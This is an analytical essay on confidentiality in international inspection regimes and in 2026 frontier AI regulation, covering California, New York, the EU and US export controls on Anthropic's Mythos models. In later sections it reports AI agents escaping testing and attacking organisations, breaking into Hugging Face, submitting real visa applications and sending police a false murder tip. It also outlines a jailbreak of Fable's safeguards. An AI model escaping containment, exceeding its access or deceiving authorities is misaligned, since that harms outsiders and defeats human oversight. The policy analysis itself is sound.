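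The process starts with declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Chemical Weapons Convention. For phosphorus trichloride and other chemicals with large civilian markets, a state reports each plant's output as a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes a year. If a neighbouring state received a similar range for the chemicals stored at a pesticide plant, it would know roughly how bad a fire could be, and the company's competitors would not learn the exact figure.

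The state that supplies a document may designate it as confidential, and the OPCW's director-general may do so if a leak could harm that state or the convention. The organisation then grades the document as restricted, protected or highly protected. Staff may see it only if they need it for their work. They sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave, and the organisation gives a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see its confidential information.

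Other governments can still receive some classified information. The OPCW routinely gives member states the declarations they need to judge whether others are complying, and they must protect what they receive. The convention's confidentiality rules mostly set conditions on sharing. This is their main difference from article 14 of the prevention articles, which lets the state of origin keep a secret from its neighbour.

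Managed access protects secrets during inspections by letting inspectors check a fact while unrelated equipment and documents stay hidden. The most detailed rules are for challenge inspections, which a member that suspects another of a breach can request at any site in that country. Inspectors looking for nerve agents at a pesticide plant, for example, negotiate with the host government over what they may see. Staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The host may also limit chemical analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products, so that the samples do not reveal the pesticide's recipe.

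If the plant has many sensitive buildings, the inspectors can choose a certain number at random. In exceptional cases, only one inspector may enter a particular area. The host must make every reasonable effort to show, by other means, that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion. It could lift part of a cover, for instance, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not use these restrictions on access to conceal a breach.

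Under managed access, the host has to offer inspectors another way of checking and keep trying to answer their question. This is more demanding than the residual duty in article 14, which a state can meet even if its neighbour still cannot judge the danger.

If confidential information leaks, the director-general must investigate and discipline any staff responsible. In serious cases the director-general can waive an employee's immunity so that a national court can try them. The convention provides for a commission to consider breaches that involve both a member state and the OPCW. But the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company whose valuable recipe was leaked by them could not claim damages from it.

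The OPCW has carried out thousands of routine inspections of chemical plants, which is good evidence that commercial secrecy and inspection can coexist. Its best-known leak, in 2019, was of internal documents about a wartime investigation rather than a plant inspection. They concerned a suspected chlorine attack in Douma, Syria. In 2020 investigators found that two former officials had breached their duties of confidentiality, but the usual disciplinary measures could do little because both had already left.

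International bodies that hold confidential files can be targets for spies. In 2018 the Dutch authorities expelled four Russian intelligence officers who had tried to hack into the OPCW's computer network from a car parked nearby. A company or government that refuses to send its most sensitive files to such a body therefore has a reasonable concern. Inspectors can reduce the risk by examining some documents on site and leaving them there.

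Challenge inspections are harder to assess because no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Managed access at a site where the government has something to hide therefore remains largely untested outside practice exercises.

### Whether governments would accept such rules for more powerful technology

Governments may have accepted these limits on secrecy only because disclosure posed little risk to national power. A safety data sheet, for example, gives a foreign army no advantage. Companies certainly thought they had something to lose, and several industry associations, including the American Chemistry Council, intervened in the glyphosate case. But although losing a recipe costs a company money, it seldom weakens the company's country.

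Treaty membership partly supports this objection. The United States, which has large pesticide and biotechnology industries, has not joined the Cartagena, Rotterdam or Stockholm treaties, though it accepted the Minamata Convention in 2013. The EU's emissions rule also fits the objection, because it overrides commercial secrecy but not defence secrecy.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states have accepted outside checks on weapons that they once considered important. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States about 28,000. Both let foreign inspectors verify the destruction of these stocks, which Russia completed in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The convention's rules on confidentiality and managed access apply to military sites as well as factories.

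However, both countries kept their nuclear weapons, and in 1985, years before the convention, the US Congress had already ordered most of the American chemical stockpile destroyed. The United States also became more cautious during the negotiations. In 1984 it proposed short-notice inspections that no state could refuse, but by 1991 it wanted more protection for sensitive sites. The American law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad.

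Inspectors under the convention also have an easier task than a worried neighbour. They look for signs of a banned activity, and a test for listed chemicals can often show whether it took place. The neighbour of a lawful pesticide plant wants to know how likely an accident is and how much damage it could do. An inspector with managed access could establish whether the tanks hold more than 50 tonnes of a toxic chemical, but such access would be less useful for judging whether the engineers have overlooked a dangerous reaction, because the inspector would have to study the secret process itself.

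The chemical industry's support for the convention suggests that factors other than the stakes also matter. American manufacturers lobbied the Senate to approve it, partly because it restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. They stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out, which made inspections easier to accept.

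## Trade secret and security clauses in frontier AI laws

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can receive industrial secrets because they must keep them confidential. California, New York and the European Union have laws on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, that also distinguish between what a company must publish and what it must tell a regulator. All three protect trade secrets. These laws require companies to inform a regulator or the public, and none obliges one state to inform another, but they show how legislators treat secrecy about AI when they require disclosure.

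### California's redaction rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), became law in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer of such a model with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must also explain how the developer protects unreleased model weights, the numbers learned in training that allow anyone who holds them to run the model.

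When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

The developer may redact passages when "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety, or US national security, or when another law requires it. If it does, it must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the full text for five years.

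Article 14 of the prevention articles has no express duty like this to give reasons. If a company says it removed two pages of test questions about dangerous viruses to protect public safety, readers can at least judge whether that reason fits the redaction. But the company only has to explain the redaction "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so its explanation can be very short.

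The trade secret ground has the same weakness as article 14, since it protects even secrets of little value. The act does not require anyone to weigh a secret against the public's interest in disclosure. The developer must keep the full text but does not have to send it to the state, so no official routinely checks the redactions. The attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, could presumably demand the text in a lawsuit. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and this ban might cover a redaction that makes the rest of a document misleading.

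A company will often have no need to redact anything, because the transparency report contains only summaries of the assessments. The company can leave a test method out of a summary and does not have to explain the omission. Similarly, Britain did not need a secrecy exception in the Sellafield case because the information it owed was narrowly defined.

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

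The redaction clause applies only to documents that developers publish, so it gives them no right to redact these confidential reports. Instead, the act exempts the reports from California's public records law and requires the office to restrict access to reports on internal use. This is close to the Chemical Weapons Convention's approach, although California's reports contain much less. An incident report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

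The definitions exclude more from disclosure than the secrecy rules do. The theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury or causes harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk. Risks from lawful federal government activity do not count as catastrophic risks, so a company's framework need not discuss lawful military use of its model.

### New York's amended law

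New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act gives rulemaking authority to a new state office (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

The amendment brought the law closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a similar transparency report. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* adds that large developers must send summaries of internal-use assessments to the state's Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the department agrees to another schedule. The grounds for redaction are nearly the same as California's and also use the word "necessary".

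According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the law as first signed let developers redact their safety protocols to protect public safety, trade secrets, or the privacy of employees and customers, or to withhold confidential or legally controlled information. The amendment removed privacy as a separate ground and added cybersecurity and national security. A company that fears sabotage or espionage now has a more direct reason to redact.

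If its power to write rules covers redactions, New York's office could narrow the exception in practice, for example by specifying what a company must show before it calls a test result a trade secret. Article 14 leaves that question to domestic law, so such a rule would also affect what the United States could call an industrial secret when dealing with another government.

### The EU's public and confidential versions

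Under article 2(3), the EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it does not affect member states' powers over national security. The treaty on nuclear accidents left out weapons in much the same way, so that governments had no need to claim secrecy. Because the AI Act excludes only systems used exclusively for these purposes, it still covers the civilian use of a model that both an army and the public use.

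Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. The Act's preamble says this summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", with due account of trade secrets. In the Commission's template, the developer lists the large public datasets it used and the internet domains from which it copied the most content. For data licensed from rights holders, it has to disclose little more than that it has licences and what kind of data they cover. The summary therefore shows roughly where the data came from but not the exact mix, which is probably what a competitor would most like to know.

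In practice, developers may disclose even less. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* describes their disclosures as vague and says the Commission questions whether leading companies comply.

The Act also requires developers to document how they trained and tested the model. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request this technical documentation. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. Most leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how to meet these duties.

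Under the Code, a company gives the AI Office its unredacted safety framework and a report on each model. It publishes only summaries, and only if they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove anything from them that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Under California's law, the state receives only summaries and incident reports, not a full report on each model.

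A company may not withhold trade secrets from the AI Office's version, but the Code allows redactions required by national security laws that bind it. The Code does not specify which country's laws count. The American government could therefore reduce what an American company tells the EU by classifying some of the information, much as a state of origin can widen the article 14 exception by broadening its own trade secret law.

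Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to keep the information they receive confidential, including trade secrets, source code and information affecting national security. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary and must delete it when they no longer need it.

| Law | What the public receives | What the regulator receives | Main grounds for withholding from the public |
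|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; transparency report with summaries of risk assessments | Summaries of internal-use assessments; incident reports | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Safety framework; similar transparency report | Summaries of internal-use assessments; incident reports | Much the same as California |
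| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Summary of training content; summaries of the framework and model report where necessary | Full framework and model report; technical documentation on request; incident reports | Trade secrets and other commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards |

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can demand information under article 91 and, if that is not enough, evaluate a model itself under article 92. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. Companies that refuse or supply misleading information risk fines.

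These powers answer the objection that nobody outside the company can check its summaries, but checking them takes skilled staff. At the European Commission's AI Office, 40 of 140 staff members work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*), and they have to supervise many companies.

### xAI's challenge to California's training data law

Another California law, AB 2013, requires disclosure about training data and contains no exception for trade secrets. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use. Developers must publish where their data came from, when they collected it, whether they licensed or bought it, and whether it includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic material, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency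 law* (2026). The law exempts systems that are built for national security or defence and that only federal bodies can use.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued California in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its complaint, which calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and describes training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public". IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution.

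The Fifth Amendment claim matters most for secrecy. The amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. In a 1984 case about Monsanto's pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property. But the Court also held that a company has no Fifth Amendment claim over data it submits knowing that the law allows the government to disclose it.

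On 5 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that xAI was entitled to sue, partly because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But the judge found xAI's property claim too abstract, because the company had to show that the information it would have to publish qualified as a trade secret. The judge decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out.

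xAI appealed. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November.

The company has a reasonable argument for stopping the law early, because winning later could not make a published secret confidential again. Some data sources may also be worth hiding. For example, a company might have found an unusually good collection of solved engineering problems, and its rivals would want to know which one.

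But the law requires only a high-level summary and, as Popular AI notes, does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works. Hattingh adds that Anthropic and OpenAI have already published summaries, so at least two of xAI's main competitors could comply. This is good evidence that companies can survive such disclosure, but weaker evidence that it is useful, because a summary can be vague enough to reveal no secrets.

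CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, which supports the law, objects that xAI claims secrecy for personal data and copyrighted works that it obtained from other people. But a collection can be a trade secret even if each item in it is public, because choosing and combining the items can take skill and money. The objection is stronger against a claim that the general types of data are secret.

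The result could affect the meaning of "industrial secrets" in article 14. If American courts accept that a list of data sources is a trade secret, the United States would have a stronger reason to withhold such a list from another government. However, xAI's complaint is about publication. Confidential disclosure to another government would damage a secret's value less, if that government kept the information secret.

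### The Commission's questions about escaped agents

In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both lost control of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

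California's SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face incident because, according to state officials, the incident fell below the mandatory threshold (GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the incident. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required this, but might not require reports of future incidents.

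The Commission was already in talks with both companies by 31 July, two days before its powers took effect. According to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission's first requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. Stanciuc adds that the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations in the EU.

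The insufficient documents show why a power to demand information matters. While disclosure was voluntary, the companies could leave information out without claiming that it was secret. Under article 91, an incomplete answer can lead to a fine.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that reaches the live internet affects the real world, but a company could argue that it never planned a test there. The Commission might avoid that argument by treating the incidents as failures to assess risk, a possibility that Stanciuc's report mentions.

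The exemption should probably not protect a company once its experiment has harmed outsiders, since they bear the risk whether or not the model is on sale. But the text leaves this uncertain. If the lawyers are right, a company could refuse to answer questions about these experiments without claiming a trade secret.

On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Formal proceedings could begin in December or January and could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

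### The American demand for incident reports

The United States government made its own demand on 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed further incidents. One of Anthropic's models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load, so the model found the real one. Another model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

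The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on advanced AI, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. Its statement, printed in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), calls reporting "a critical national security obligation" and "not optional", but cites no statute and names no penalty.

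The statement does not mention trade secrets either, so in principle a company could not rely on one to stay silent about an incident. But the company can decide how much detail "disclose" requires, at least until the government sets out a procedure. The task force assigned that procedure to Emil Michael, a Pentagon official. Federal agencies also published voluntary guidance, which covers near misses, asking companies to preserve evidence and look for root causes. But on 30 November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decided how, when and what to report.

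Anthropic's public report is an example of that discretion. The task force had told the company that it expected "immediate and full transparency" towards the public. According to Curi and colleagues, the report confirmed several incidents, including the one in Philadelphia, but gave no details about the other government agencies involved. There could be a good reason for this, such as protecting an agency's website from imitators, but readers cannot tell without an explanation like the one SB 53 requires for redactions.

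Delay can also make a report much less useful. Hoefer notes that the model sent its false tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. A duty to report "immediately" after discovery does not shorten the time before discovery, so a state that wants early warning would also need companies to monitor their models.

Hoefer points out that a candid report would help engineers prevent the next incident, but would also show a plaintiff or prosecutor what the company knew and when. Like the pesticide company with its near misses, an AI company may therefore prefer a vaguer report. GovAI recommends testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. This could produce better reports, but the protection should not let companies hide an incident from the people it harmed.

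The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (Moran, 2026), a bill proposed in June, would have certain developers report incidents to the US Secretary of Commerce, which could put the demand on a firmer legal basis.

### What foreign governments can learn from these reports

SB 53 lets California officials send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but does not list foreign governments as recipients. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized yearly summary of incidents that leaves out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or American national security. Other governments may be able to read the summary and learn that an AI agent had escaped somewhere, but they probably could not learn from it that the agent had entered hospitals in their own countries.

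The October demand might help a foreign victim a little more. The task force told Anthropic to be open with "the entities involved", which could include a company or agency abroad. But the expectation still falls on Anthropic, and the United States did not promise to pass anything on to another government.

The US government may also hold unpublished safety information. In June 2026 Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter about reports that the government had told its AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If those reports are accurate, another state would have no right under any of these laws to ask for the findings. But article 8 of the prevention articles would require a state of origin to share such findings if they were relevant to a risk of significant harm abroad, unless it could justify withholding them.

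The AI Act lets the EU get information from American companies without asking the American government, because it applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market. Article 78 also lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries under suitable confidentiality agreements. This could help a country whose own market is too small to influence a developer, although the EU has no duty to share.

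The EU's leverage over AI companies depends on whether they want to sell there and whether their home governments let them. A model used only inside an American laboratory may never trigger the AI Act's main duties. The 2026 dispute over access to Anthropic's Mythos model concerned whether foreigners could use a frontier model at all.

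## American limits on foreign access to frontier AI models in 2026

Anthropic develops its Mythos models in the United States, so the United States is the state of origin for any harm they cause abroad. In 2026, Anthropic and the American government each kept frontier models from foreign users, including allied governments.

These disputes were mostly about access to a model, meaning the ability to run it and see how it responds. If Article 8 of the prevention articles covered AI, it would entitle other states to information about the model's risks, including test results, known ways around the safeguards, and accounts of past incidents, but not to the model itself. Access is still valuable because a government that can run a model does not have to trust the company's account of it.

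### The Commission's requests for Mythos

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the company tightly limited access because of cybersecurity fears. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both defenders who repair them and attackers who exploit them. At this stage Anthropic was withholding the model from nearly everyone, including Americans, and no published government order required it to.

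According to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026), European Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to learn more about what Mythos could do and to ask for EU access to it. Any final decision would probably need approval, and Anthropic maintained that the US government had to agree.

The legal basis for that position is unclear. The government first used export controls on an AI model two weeks later, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, filed in a lawsuit over government records. Anthropic may have had a private understanding with officials, or it may have been cautious. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* mentions an attempt by President Trump to blacklist the company, which gave it reason for caution.

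This left the Commission in an awkward position, because Anthropic could say that the decision was up to the US government, which had published no decision that the Commission could dispute.

The Commission had a good argument for access, because European hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones and need to repair the same flaws. The argument for caution was also reasonable, since a spy or criminal could misuse the model from any additional organisation with access. Europe also gains something without access, because a software company that repairs a flaw normally sends the repair to customers everywhere.

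### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June President Trump signed an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".

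The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models.

The order does not mention foreign governments. It does not stop a developer from sharing a model with an ally or require anyone to warn an ally about one. Its wording does not require the trusted partners to be American, although its stated purpose is to strengthen the United States.

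The government has good reasons to classify the test itself. An adversary could learn from the questions which attacks the NSA worries about, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. These reasons apply much less to the result. The government could tell an ally that a particular model had crossed the threshold, and roughly what kind of attack it could carry out, without revealing the questions. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so its drafters did not expect the results to stay entirely inside the government.

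The review could also give the government much more information about risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and safety tests. It also warns that collecting these details in federal systems could attract attackers. This is a reason to limit how many people hold the full files, but a short description of the danger a model poses would be far less useful to a thief.

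Because the review is voluntary, the government may never receive some of this information. But article 8 also covers information that only the company holds, so the United States could not excuse a failure to inform other states by saying that only the company had the test results.

### The June export control directive

Ten days after the order, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a compulsory export control directive from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States.

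Anthropic had widely released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, that week. To comply, the company switched off both models for everyone, Americans included. Protect Democracy says Anthropic had ninety minutes to do so. The company probably could not tell quickly enough which of its customers were foreign. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality.

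The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. The company said the technique was to ask the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws, and that this had exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic added that it had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others, and that nobody had yet found a method that bypassed them broadly.

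Anthropic's account warrants some caution because the company wanted its product back on sale. Officials may have had intelligence they could not put in a letter, or may have feared that a narrow bypass would lead to a broader one. If they thought foreign spies were about to exploit the model, a ban on foreigners would make some sense. Otherwise the ban addresses the concern poorly, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak just as effectively.

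As the judges in the Djibouti case recognised, reasons help the other side respond. Anthropic was given none, and a letter naming the bypass would have let it propose a repair straight away. A repair seems to have been possible, since Forlini (2026), in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the government later worked with the company to strengthen security before the models returned.

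Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts.

Other states could see the directive as protecting foreigners as well as Americans from a dangerous product, in line with the duty in article 3 of the prevention articles to take appropriate measures to prevent harm. But people abroad had already used Fable for several days, so if the bypass was serious, their governments needed to know what it allowed an attacker to do. They could read Anthropic's description, but the American government published none.

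The government relaxed the ban for Americans first, letting Anthropic release Mythos 5 on 26 June to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). Protect Democracy notes that the names of these trusted partners and the criteria for choosing them were not public. On 30 June the bureau lifted all export controls on both models.

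Lifting the controls did not immediately give the EU access to Mythos. Anthropic had invited the EU's cybersecurity agency to use the model, but on 1 July the Commission said the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access". MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to step up its talks with the company. One day was too short to set up secure access, so the delay at that point is not evidence that Anthropic or the US government was still refusing access. It still shows that an offer of access can be of little use until the company, the recipient and the state of origin have all settled the details.

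A month later the Commission gained its powers under the AI Act, which do not depend on an invitation.

### The unpublished review framework

The White House completed the voluntary review framework by its August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that American allies were among those still waiting to see the rules. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

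Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art". It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is understandable for a review of early access, but other states may worry about open models too, because nobody can withdraw them after release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners.

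A foreign government therefore could not tell whether the United States had reviewed a particular model, or whether a company that joined the review could still show the model to an ally.

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. It said it wanted only unclassified material, such as the procedure and the terms of participation, not the classified test. The group argued that the information would be out of date within weeks because companies release new models so often. Global 2000 had a similar problem at Mochovce.

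Another group of campaigners wrote to the president on 9 September. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they ask for the framework to be published but accept that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some parts. This is close to the principle behind the residual duty.

In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement between the two sides that month. On 30 October the government nevertheless withheld all 30 records it had found (60 pages) and supplied an index describing each record and the legal ground for withholding it. The table is based on the summary in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

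| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; the privileges for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice |
| A draft executive order of 24 May, the only record listed on legal authority | 7 | The same privileges |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential commercial information |

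The government's case for withholding information is strongest for the partners' names. Disclosing them would help a spy who wants to use a restricted model target the least careful organisation that has it. The names also came from companies' confidential customer lists, and foreign governments have little safety reason to ask for them.

Secrecy for the whole framework is harder to justify. On 3 August a White House official reportedly said that something being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In October the government relied on the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information, and wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Either somebody had classified the framework since August or the official was wrong about its status. Officials had also discussed it with several companies, although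 the companies may have sent staff with security clearances.

The government said it could not separate out any part of the 60 pages for release. That is hard to believe, because the document presumably includes routine matters such as how a company applies for a review. Even Slovakia's nuclear regulator released some of what Global 2000 had requested.

An American requester still has advantages that a foreign government would lack under article 14. The index gives a ground for withholding each record, which article 14 does not expressly require. A federal judge can also read the withheld records in private, as the judge in the Blaškić procedure could, and can order their release. By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's grounds.

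### Britain's AI Security Institute

While the lawsuit was under way, the US government also tried to delay tests by Britain, an ally. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 to examine the most advanced models, and leading companies have voluntarily let it test them before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through these tests.

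In September Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute its new model Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to some American organisations. On 24 September the press reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until the United States had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the president's staff. A British official confirmed the report. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September.

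One of the two reasons an American official gave was that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. This is a serious argument, because a new model might find a flaw in American government software, and officials would want to repair it before anyone else finds it. But it justifies a delay only until the repair is finished. Britain probably uses some of the same software and has just as much reason to want an early warning.

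The official's other reason was that "they're American companies". That explains why Washington can influence them, but not how a British test would endanger anyone.

The official also said that having the United States review a model first is "our policy with every new frontier model". But the British institute had tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch, at about the same time as the American government. The policy may have been newer than the official suggested, or the United States may previously have allowed the two reviews to overlap.

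Testing before release matters a great deal to the institute. Once a model is on sale, British experts can use it as customers, but they can no longer persuade the developer to fix problems first. Anthropic said it was working with the American government to extend Mythos 5.1 to more partners, including international ones, as quickly as possible.

The United States reportedly dropped the request within three weeks. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account in the Straits Times, cites an 11 October Telegraph report that American developers could again give Britain early access. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately comment, so the evidence for the reversal is weaker than for the request.

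Even if the report is right, the change permits companies to share but does not require them to, and the American government did not promise to pass on its own findings. Two days later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that one question secrecy still left open was whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In mid-November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed out that the institute has no legal power to demand a model and relies on the companies' goodwill.

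The British government seems to have drawn a similar lesson. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the government was preparing to call for international regulation just as it regained access.

### What foreign governments received

Foreign governments were not entirely without information during these disputes, and some had more access than others.

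| Foreign body | Access to models | Information about risks |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency | An offer of Mythos for the agency, with no working access by 1 July | Talks planned for May about what Mythos could do; later, documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about escaped agents |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Tests of Fable 5's safeguards before launch; no Mythos 5.1 in September | The results of its own tests |
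| Other governments | Fable 5 as ordinary customers, except while the June directive applied | Documents that the companies and outside researchers published |

Developers commonly release a system card with a major model. The card can be quite detailed, describing the model's abilities, the tests it went through and its remaining weaknesses. A foreign government can read the card even if it cannot use the model. But the developer decides what to include, and a reader without access to the model cannot repeat the tests.

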